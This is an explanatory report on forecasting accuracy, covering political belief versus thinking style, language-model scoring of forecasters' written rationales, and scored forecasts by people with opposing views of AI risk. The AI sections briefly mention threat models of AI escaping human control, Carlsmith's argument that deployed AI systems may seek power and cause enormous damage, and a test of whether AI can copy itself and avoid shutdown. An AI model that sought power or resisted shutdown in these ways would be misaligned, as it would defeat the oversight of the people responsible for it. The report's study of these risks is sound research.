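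If forecasting does moderate people's views, that could explain some of the link between moderation and accuracy in Tetlock's data. An expert who noticed her forecasts failing might have become both more accurate and less extreme. Her moderate politics would then be a result of good thinking habits, and adopting moderate views wouldn't make anyone else a better forecaster.

### How much difference the overlap could hide

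If Tetlock's experts resembled the participants in the study by Bowes and colleagues, differences in rigidity would have had almost no effect on his comparison of the accuracy of left and right. The gap of about 0.1 standard deviations in that study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between politics and rigidity, and Tetlock's correlation between thinking style and accuracy was at least about 0.15. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.15 gives a rough estimate of the effect, which is less than 0.01.

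Tetlock's experts may have been more divided than that. But even if both correlations were 0.3, their product would be 0.09. An expert from the more open-minded camp would then forecast more accurately than one from the other camp about 55% of the time. Tetlock could easily have missed a difference that small, but it would be a poor guide to which experts to trust.

*Predicting progress*, a preprint, compares ideology and thinking style more directly, using a three-year tournament in which 520 participants forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Political ideology was of limited use for predicting their accuracy, while intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge has limits, predicted it consistently. Humbler forecasters revised their predictions more often and were better at judging how uncertain to be.

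This supports Tetlock's claim with different people and questions. But intelligence was also of limited use as a predictor, whereas it predicted accuracy about twice as well as open-mindedness did in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. So how much thinking style matters compared with other traits still seems to depend on the tournament and on how researchers measure style.

Tetlock's result holds up reasonably well as a claim about average accuracy. Whether an expert is on the left or the right is still, by itself, a weak predictor of how good their forecasts will be. But the studies of economists and credit analysts show that beliefs can affect forecasts, and that we should expect this when the data are poor and the forecast depends on policies that the left and right judge differently.

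Left-right politics may also be a poor guide to the effects of optimism and pessimism. *Predicting progress* used an automated analysis of what participants wrote and found that the accurate forecasters focused on base rates and uncertainty, while the inaccurate ones tended to rely on general pessimism. Pessimism may have made their forecasts worse, or people who hadn't thought much about a question may have assumed things would get worse.

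## Whether thinking style can be judged from what people write

*Predicting progress* found signs of good and bad forecasting in what its participants wrote. Readers of newspapers and blogs can usually judge commentators only by their writing, because most commentators have no scored record and have never filled in a questionnaire about how they think. Merkle and colleagues point out that even when forecasts are clear, it often takes months or years to learn whether they were accurate.

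### What word counts could detect

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, tested whether software could recognize good forecasters from their language alone. They used 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. When the task was to separate the 500 most accurate users from the 500 least accurate, software put about 70% of them in the right group. With 1,000 users in each group, which brought in many average forecasters, the best program classified 65% correctly.

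The accurate group wrote longer explanations, quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. They also wrote more about the past, while the inaccurate group wrote more about the present and future, in phrases such as "will continue to" and "there will be".

Even a single written explanation helped somewhat to identify accurate forecasters. Zong and colleagues used software to rank users whose data it had not been trained on, based on the first explanation each had written. Of the 100 users ranked highest, between 64 and 67 belonged to the more accurate half, depending on the program. When users were ranked by the accuracy of their first forecast instead, the figure was 62. The explanation was therefore about as useful as the first result and was available immediately, though a single result is a poor guide to skill.

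Expressions of uncertainty are harder to interpret. The more accurate users of Good Judgment Open made more uncertain statements, as one would expect of foxes. But Zong and colleagues also studied 19 financial analysts who forecast company earnings. When they compared forecasts by the same analyst, the more accurate ones came with fewer uncertain statements.

Both results make sense if good forecasters hedge more in general but know when they can be sure. An analyst might write plainly about a company she has followed for years and cautiously about one she has just picked up. Writers who hedge more would then be more accurate than other writers, but less accurate in the articles where they hedge most. Zong and colleagues found that the analysts who hedged more had smaller errors on average, which gives this explanation some support, but 19 people are too few to establish it.

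*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) examined more specific habits of reasoning. Two of the best signs of an accurate forecaster were comparing the event with similar past events and weighing conflicting considerations. The study's software detected this weighing partly from words such as "however", which a writer can use without weighing anything.

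### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

A language model can judge both what a sentence means and which words it contains. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock (2026), used one, GPT-4o, to score explanations from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in the 2011–2015 tournament. They kept each forecaster's first explanation on each yes-or-no question and dropped any under ten words, many of which were stock phrases. This left 55,463 explanations, with a median length of 35 words.

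In one of them, written on 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume by the end of the year. The forecaster explained that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons, a subject the United States kept raising.

The model scored each of sixty reasoning patterns as 0 (absent), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). For example, Timing is present when forecasters consider how long an event has left to happen, and Simplification Bias is present when they oversimplify a complicated situation. The researchers had written down in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. More than 90% of the clearly significant correlations went in the direction they had predicted.

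To measure the accuracy of a single forecast, they compared it with the median of the eleven previous forecasts on the same question:

accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

Suppose the crowd had given the talks a 10% chance, and they did not resume. The crowd would have scored 0.01 and the forecaster 0.0004, so the forecaster would have beaten the crowd by about 0.01. This comparison keeps people from looking good just because they chose easy questions. For each forecaster with at least ten explanations in a season, the researchers also averaged performance relative to other people on the same questions.

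They then combined the patterns into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives weight to the patterns that help predict accuracy and drops the rest. To keep chance results from making the score look more predictive than it was, they set the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

The composite correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. On the same data, the correlations for older text-analysis methods were 0.06 and 0.39. Correlations are lower for single forecasts because luck strongly affects each result but largely averages out over many questions.

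### From correlations to odds

These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance of picking the better of two forecasters. Take two people at random and calculate the difference between their composite scores and the difference between their accuracy scores. If both traits follow bell curves, the two differences also have a correlation of r, and they point the same way with this probability:

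chance that the better-rated person is more accurate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The arcsine is in radians, so the chance runs from 50% when r is 0 to 100% when r is 1. A correlation of 0.51 gives 67%, so a reader who always picked the better-rated forecaster would be wrong a third of the time. A correlation of 0.19 gives 56%. The 56% is rougher because single forecasts don't follow a bell curve closely and 9% of them tied exactly with the crowd.

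The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, with its correlation of 0.10, gave only 53%. But it measured a single trait, while the researchers chose the composite's weights to predict accuracy.

A forecaster's track record predicts future accuracy better than the composite does. Karvetski and colleagues tested this by using one season's data to predict accuracy in the next, across 990 cases where a forecaster took part in both. The table shows the average correlations, with the corresponding odds in brackets.

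| What the reader knows | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 (54%) | 0.70 (75%) |
| Average size of forecast revisions (smaller is better) | 0.13 (54%) | 0.57 (69%) |
| Composite score from explanations | 0.16 (55%) | 0.55 (69%) |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 (53%) | 0.52 (67%) |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.05 (52%) | 0.43 (64%) |
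| Length of explanations | 0.03 (51%) | 0.30 (60%) |

The accuracy measure in this comparison gave more weight to forecasters who answered more questions, so the figures in the last column aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.51. For a single forecast, the explanation was slightly more informative than the forecaster's record. The explanation may show when a usually good forecaster has done poorly.

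The composite was also better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted individual forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. For forecasters, accuracy kept improving further up the scale, but it still improved most at the bottom.

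A reader can therefore use explanations to rule out some bad forecasts, but shouldn't expect to find the best one. Averaging forecasts reduces even this benefit. When Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only those with the best explanations, the median forecast hardly improved, because a few extreme forecasts have little effect on a median anyway. Selecting forecasters by the typical quality of their explanations worked better.

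### Signs of dogmatism and political belief

Several of the sixty patterns concern political belief, open-mindedness or dogmatism, so they bear on whether accuracy depends on what experts believe or how they think.

The Political Preference pattern was meant to identify forecasters who favoured one outcome for political reasons. The researchers expected it to go with worse forecasts but did not test this, because the model detected it in fewer than 1% of explanations and they dropped all patterns that rare. They designed the other patterns to describe reasoning on any topic. The study therefore supports the claim that reasoning style predicts accuracy, but it can't show whether style predicts accuracy better than political belief does.

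The pattern for actively open-minded thinking had no weight in the composite for single forecasts and a tiny positive weight (0.003) in the one for forecasters. Dialectical Reasoning, which covers acknowledging conflicting points, had no weight in either. Open-mindedness could still be useful, because LASSO can drop a pattern that correlates with accuracy if other patterns contain the same information, and a person has little room to consider the other side in 35 words. In an ordinary regression that kept every pattern, open-mindedness had a weight of 0.019 for forecasters, about a third of the largest weight.

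Weaknesses associated with hedgehogs were more informative than strengths associated with foxes. Simplification Bias had the largest negative weight for forecasters (−0.036). Confirmation Bias (citing only evidence for a favoured outcome) and the Inside View (analysing a case without asking what happened in similar ones) also had negative weights.

Two patterns that express certainty had weights with opposite signs. Extreme Confidence, which includes saying that an event "will" happen or is nearly certain, had the largest negative weight for single forecasts (−0.019). Inevitable or Impossible, which covers calling an outcome one or the other, had a positive weight for both single forecasts (0.011) and forecasters (0.014). The regression may explain some of this difference if the model often finds both patterns in the same explanation, because each weight shows only what that pattern adds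 when the other is held constant.

A forecaster can be right to call something impossible, for example when a treaty needs the approval of a parliament that won't meet again before the deadline. A reader who marks down every confident sentence would rate this forecaster the same as one who rules out the treaty only because they distrust the government.

Hedging isn't a reliable sign of good judgment either. In the composite, speculative terms such as "could" and "might" counted against a forecaster, although Zong and colleagues found that accurate forecasters expressed more uncertainty. The phrases their software associated with accuracy included "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely", which at least commit the writer to one side of 50%, while "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

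GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but GPT-4o's judgments also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When asked about one pattern at a time, it found at least some Simplification Bias in 494 of 500 explanations. It was much more selective when it could compare that pattern with the other 59. A reader who looks only for oversimplification in an opponent's article may well make the same mistake.

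### How human readers did

During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the explanations from 1 to 5. These raters should have been good judges, because they had already forecast the same questions and used a checklist that the Good Judgment Project developed for its training. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

In a later Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork, participants rated how helpful each other's explanations were for updating their own forecasts. The researchers applied the composite to 42,809 of these explanations without changing its weights. The table compares the human ratings, averaged over several people, with the composite.

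| What the ratings had to predict | Composite score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: single forecasts | 0.23 (57%) | 0.07 (52%) |
| Tournament: forecasters | 0.50 (67%) | 0.40 (63%) |
| Teamwork experiment: single forecasts | 0.16 (55%) | 0.19 (56%) |
| Teamwork experiment: forecasters | 0.46 (65%) | 0.33 (61%) |

In the tournament, human ratings of single explanations were almost useless. Even the 52% depended on pooling about eleven ratings per explanation. Pairs of raters agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.33). If all the raters agreed to that extent, a single person's ratings would have correlated with accuracy at about 0.04, which gives odds of 51%.

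Raters strongly favored longer explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, so the longer of two explanations got the higher rating about 71% of the time. In the same data, length was almost uncorrelated with forecast accuracy (−0.03). Raters also rewarded facts, which did correlate with accuracy, but gave them too much weight. They hardly penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast in the researchers' analysis.

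There is some basis for preferring long explanations. People who habitually wrote more were somewhat better forecasters, perhaps because they put in more effort. But this doesn't help a reader decide whether a particular long article is right.

The tournament comparison was also unfair to the human raters, because the language model was given each forecaster's probability and they were not. A match between the probability and the explanation had the largest positive weight in the composite, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. The raters could not tell when a forecaster had described an event as unlikely but given it 60%. The probability could also have helped the model judge other patterns, such as extreme confidence.

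In the teamwork experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did. They also helped distinguish good forecasts from better ones, where the composite was mostly no longer useful. This is possibly because participants were asked whether an explanation helped them forecast, rather than whether it followed a checklist. Even so, their ratings correlated more strongly with an explanation's length than with any other single measure.

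The two kinds of rating overlapped only partly, so it would make sense to use both. The correlations in the table imply that the best weighted combination would reach a correlation of about 0.22 for single forecasts in the teamwork experiment, compared with 0.19 for human ratings alone. For forecasters, it would reach 0.48, barely better than the composite's 0.46.

GPT-4o's training data ran up to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions and biased the model towards explanations that pointed to the right answer. But the questions in the teamwork experiment weren't settled until the summer of 2025, and the composite did almost as well on them, so this bias can't account for most of its success in the tournament.

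### Short explanations and public arguments

Both of Karvetski and colleagues' datasets consist of brief notes by people who knew their forecasts would be scored. Opinion articles are much longer and often contain no probability, which makes it impossible to check them for the most useful sign in the composite. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that even in the tournament, explanations could leave out the forecasters' real reasons or justify a number they had already chosen. This problem is probably worse in public writing, because a columnist who wants to persuade readers may leave out the best objection to her view even when her private forecast takes full account of it.

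Tournament forecasters had little to gain from revealing their politics, which may be why the model rarely detected a political preference. Such preferences are common in public commentary, so a composite with weights from the tournament might miss one of the most useful warning signs or treat harmless passion as bad reasoning. The tournament's questions also mattered, because most were about whether a geopolitical event would happen within months, and Timing was among the most useful patterns for forecasters. An author has little opportunity to show that skill in an essay about the next thirty years.

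Differences in writing ability could also mislead readers, since a careful thinker who writes poorly or in a second language could easily look careless. Zong and colleagues warn that they didn't check whether their software treated different groups of people fairly, and they advise against using it for decisions that affect careers.

### Imitating good style

Writers can also learn to show the signs of good reasoning once readers reward those signs. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned probability training in the tournament, which provides some evidence of this. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who did not. The trained group's explanations contained more statistical reasoning, more facts and more of the recommended forecasting practices. They were also longer, averaging 42.5 words against 29, but the differences in reasoning remained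 after the researchers controlled for length.

The trained newcomers' forecasts were no more accurate than the untrained group's, averaging −0.12 and −0.13 respectively on the standardized scale. The groups were too small to rule out an improvement of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, and earlier analyses of the tournament found that training helped. The trained forecasters were also trying to forecast well, not to impress anyone. But their explanations changed in ways that readers would take for better judgment, without a reliable improvement in accuracy.

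Deliberate imitation would weaken these signs further. Suppose 60% of good forecasters and 30% of poor ones mention in their writing how often similar events have happened. If the two groups are equal in size, someone who mentions this has a 67% chance of being a good forecaster. Now suppose readers begin to reward the habit, and half of the people in each group who lacked it adopt it. Then 80% of good forecasters and 65% of poor ones have the habit, and the chance falls to 55%.

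Some signs of thinking style are harder to fake than others. Anyone can add "however" or "I may be wrong" to a finished article. But when a writer says that seven of the last forty similar governments fell within a year, readers can check the claim. When a writer names an event that would change her mind, readers can hold her to that if the event happens.

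## What happened when people with opposite views of AI made forecasts

Most public arguments about AI contain no probabilities or dates, so nobody can score them. But since 2021, people with opposing views of AI have made numerical forecasts in tournaments and surveys, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Capability forecasts and outcome forecasts

"AI optimist" can mean someone who expects AI to advance quickly or who expects it to do more good than harm. A capability forecast is about how fast AI will advance, such as the chance that a system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An outcome forecast is about whether its effects will be good or bad, such as the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The table gives an example of each combination.

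| | Expects good results | Expects bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | AI soon cures diseases and makes people much richer | AI soon escapes human control |
| Slow progress | AI remains a useful tool, like earlier software | AI disappoints, and a collapse in investment hurts the economy |

Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters don't match these combinations. Someone who fears that AI will soon escape human control believes in powerful technology, as a boomster does, but expects ruin, as a doomster does. Someone who thinks AI is overrated doubts technology, as a doomster would, but may be optimistic about the future.

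People who expect fast AI progress tend to be fearful in some groups and hopeful in others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast AI progress for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

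The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, found the opposite pattern in its three-year survey of forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The table shows the institute's spring 2026 results, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The second column gives the median year in which each group expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

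| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

In this panel, the groups that expected faster progress were also more hopeful about its effects.

Someone can expect scores on AI tests, known as benchmarks, to rise quickly and still expect AI to take a long time to match human workers, because they think the tests are a poor measure of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected AI to match human workers fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that this will take decades. Scoring only benchmark forecasts can't settle a disagreement like this.

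### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-run events. They explained their forecasts in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuading others. Since they couldn't wait until 2100 to score long-range forecasts, they based those rewards partly on how well people predicted other participants' answers.

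The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the institute. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Most of this gap seems to have come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, rather than from different forecasts of AI capabilities. If capability forecasts had caused the gap, it should have closed when both groups assumed the same progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the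 superforecasters' to six times. However, the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

The experts weren't typical of AI researchers. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with about 9% of superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their worry may reflect a general expectation of disaster, or a general doubt that governments can prevent it, more than anything particular to AI.

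Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when a wrong forecast is unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit an honest belief that the danger starts only when AI becomes much more capable.

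Short-run scores can't distinguish between a worried participant and an unworried one if both make the same forecasts for 2024, however much they disagree about 2100.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found only near-zero, statistically insignificant correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-run risks. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had almost the same scores, and the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

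These correlations resemble Tetlock's older result that optimists and pessimists forecast about equally well, but they are weak evidence about beliefs on AI in particular. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. Also, most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, so a participant's score depended more on questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy than on questions about AI.

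The participants also differed little in skill. They did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the rule of always predicting no change, or the rule of predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

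On AI, nearly everyone expected too little. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
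| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

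The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. The experts on each subject were probably different people, but the pattern matches the earlier example of the boomster and the doomster, whose fixed leanings helped their accuracy in one region and hurt it in another.

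### Why four AI questions are little more than one test

The experts did better on all four AI questions, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. All four questions measure what AI systems can do with problems stated in words, and the same advances in training and computing power raised AI performance on all of them. A forecaster who underestimated those advances could have been wrong on all four questions because of that one mistake.

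Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the forecaster's errors on them. If the errors on four questions are unrelated, r is 0 and the questions count as four. If r is 0.5, they count as 1.6, and if r is 0.8, they count as about 1.2.

If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four results as independent, we can multiply the probabilities each group gave to find how likely it considered all four together. This gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, which is about 65 times as high. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better should then be 98% sure that it was the experts.

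At the other extreme, any advance big enough to win the gold medal would also have guaranteed the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four results is then the probability of the medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts gave the results less than four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the undecided person should be only 79% sure. The truth is between these two cases, probably nearer to the second.

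The two groups tied over all 38 questions, but the experts were much more accurate on the four about AI. If we score those four as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58 (lower is better). A lead of less than 0.03 on each of the other 34 questions would be enough for the superforecasters to draw level.

Other contests don't confirm that experts are better at forecasting AI. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks in the later tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress in both that contest and a follow-up for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more.

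According to Hadshar, participants in the 2022 tournament knew that AI had been advancing faster than predicted, and some gave this as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. They still underestimated progress, which is a worse error because they knew that earlier forecasts had done the same. However, all these contests took place during a single period of rapid progress.

More results from the tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

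### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI. It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 who were seriously concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

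The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the other side's arguments were not the reason.

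Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, which the Forecasting Research Institute took as moderate evidence against the idea that they had misunderstood each other. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

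The two groups disagreed about how much further AI would go, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. So capability forecasts still mattered, but the disagreement was about systems far beyond human level, which no current benchmark measures. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

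Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that, averaged over the possible answers, one of the top questions would narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Questions about economic effects and most measures of AI capability were expected to change minds even less.

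### Base rates and arguments with many steps

The sceptics reasoned that the world tends to change slowly, so a rapid end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both groups started from past cases, but they disagreed about which ones resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and counting cases can't settle that disagreement.

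The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one such argument about AI up to 2070, and Hadshar lists the probabilities he gave to four of its steps, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- People will be able to build advanced AI systems that can plan, at an affordable cost (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
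- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. A sceptic who accepts the structure of the argument but halves each probability gets 0.8%. Moderate doubts about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion.

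A long argument can also fail at a step its author never noticed, which is a good reason to distrust one that depends on every step being true. But in the concerned group's summary, it is survival that requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. If humanity needs five safeguards and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 59%. Sceptics and concerned participants can both distrust long chains of events and still disagree about whether disaster or safety needs the longer one.

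In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group might not favor theoretical arguments in general, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a bad guide, while people who expect continuity can point to the past as evidence. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Researchers would have to check whether the same people also trust such arguments on other subjects to find out whether the two groups differ in how they think.

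The project can't separate the effects of thinking style from those of belief, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts. The institute also noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. With only 11 people on each side, any of these differences could have contributed to the gap or had nothing to do with it. Many participants on both sides were humble about their ability to predict so far ahead, so an extreme forecast in this group wasn't a sure sign of dogmatism.

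### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent capability forecasts have also often been too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

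A reader's comment below that article gives a reason to be cautious about one result. The set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A system able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. Luck matters more than that 5% implies, because the record is the best score among many models.

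AI progress also nearly overtook the panel's forecasts from spring 2026. Experts expected that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a human 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

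Panel members have revised their views in the direction of these surprises. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures. The superforecasters had started lower and ended almost level with the experts.

### Forecasts that were too fast

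Some well-known forecasters made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In an update, they report that by July 2026 the figure looked more like 75%. A year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality at 65% of the predicted pace, and 16 months at 75%.

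These averages include both accurate and inaccurate predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They had a reason to grade themselves generously, but they chose the method that made their scenario look worse.

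An earlier forecast of fast AI progress, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, has had mixed results. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* says the essay was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves open the prediction that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It also says AI revenue was well below what Aschenbrenner expected, though revenue was slightly above the forecast in *AI 2027*.

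### Fast and slow forecasters on the same questions

Comparing forecasters who expect fast AI progress with those who expect slow progress is fairer when they have answered the same questions, as the 421 people in the survey on 2025 did. Their median forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
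| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

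People who expected AI to match human workers by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, those who expected it later had an average score of 0.059, and those who expected it by 2030 had an average of −0.014. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

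This is the best direct comparison of people who expect fast and slow AI progress, but the forecasters held a narrow range of views. Nine-tenths of them expected AI to match human workers by 2040, so the "slow" group included few people who thought it would take a century. The outcomes of the benchmark questions also shared a common cause, as in the 2022 tournament. Scores rose faster than most people expected on Cybench and more slowly on SWE-bench Verified, so a general tendency to expect fast or slow progress helped on some questions and hurt on others.

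The date of a forecast may have mattered as much as the forecaster's general view of AI. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. A fair comparison of two people's records therefore has to account for the information available to each when they made their forecasts.

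About a third of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration overall. These forecasters knew the benchmarks well and had past scores to extrapolate from. They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

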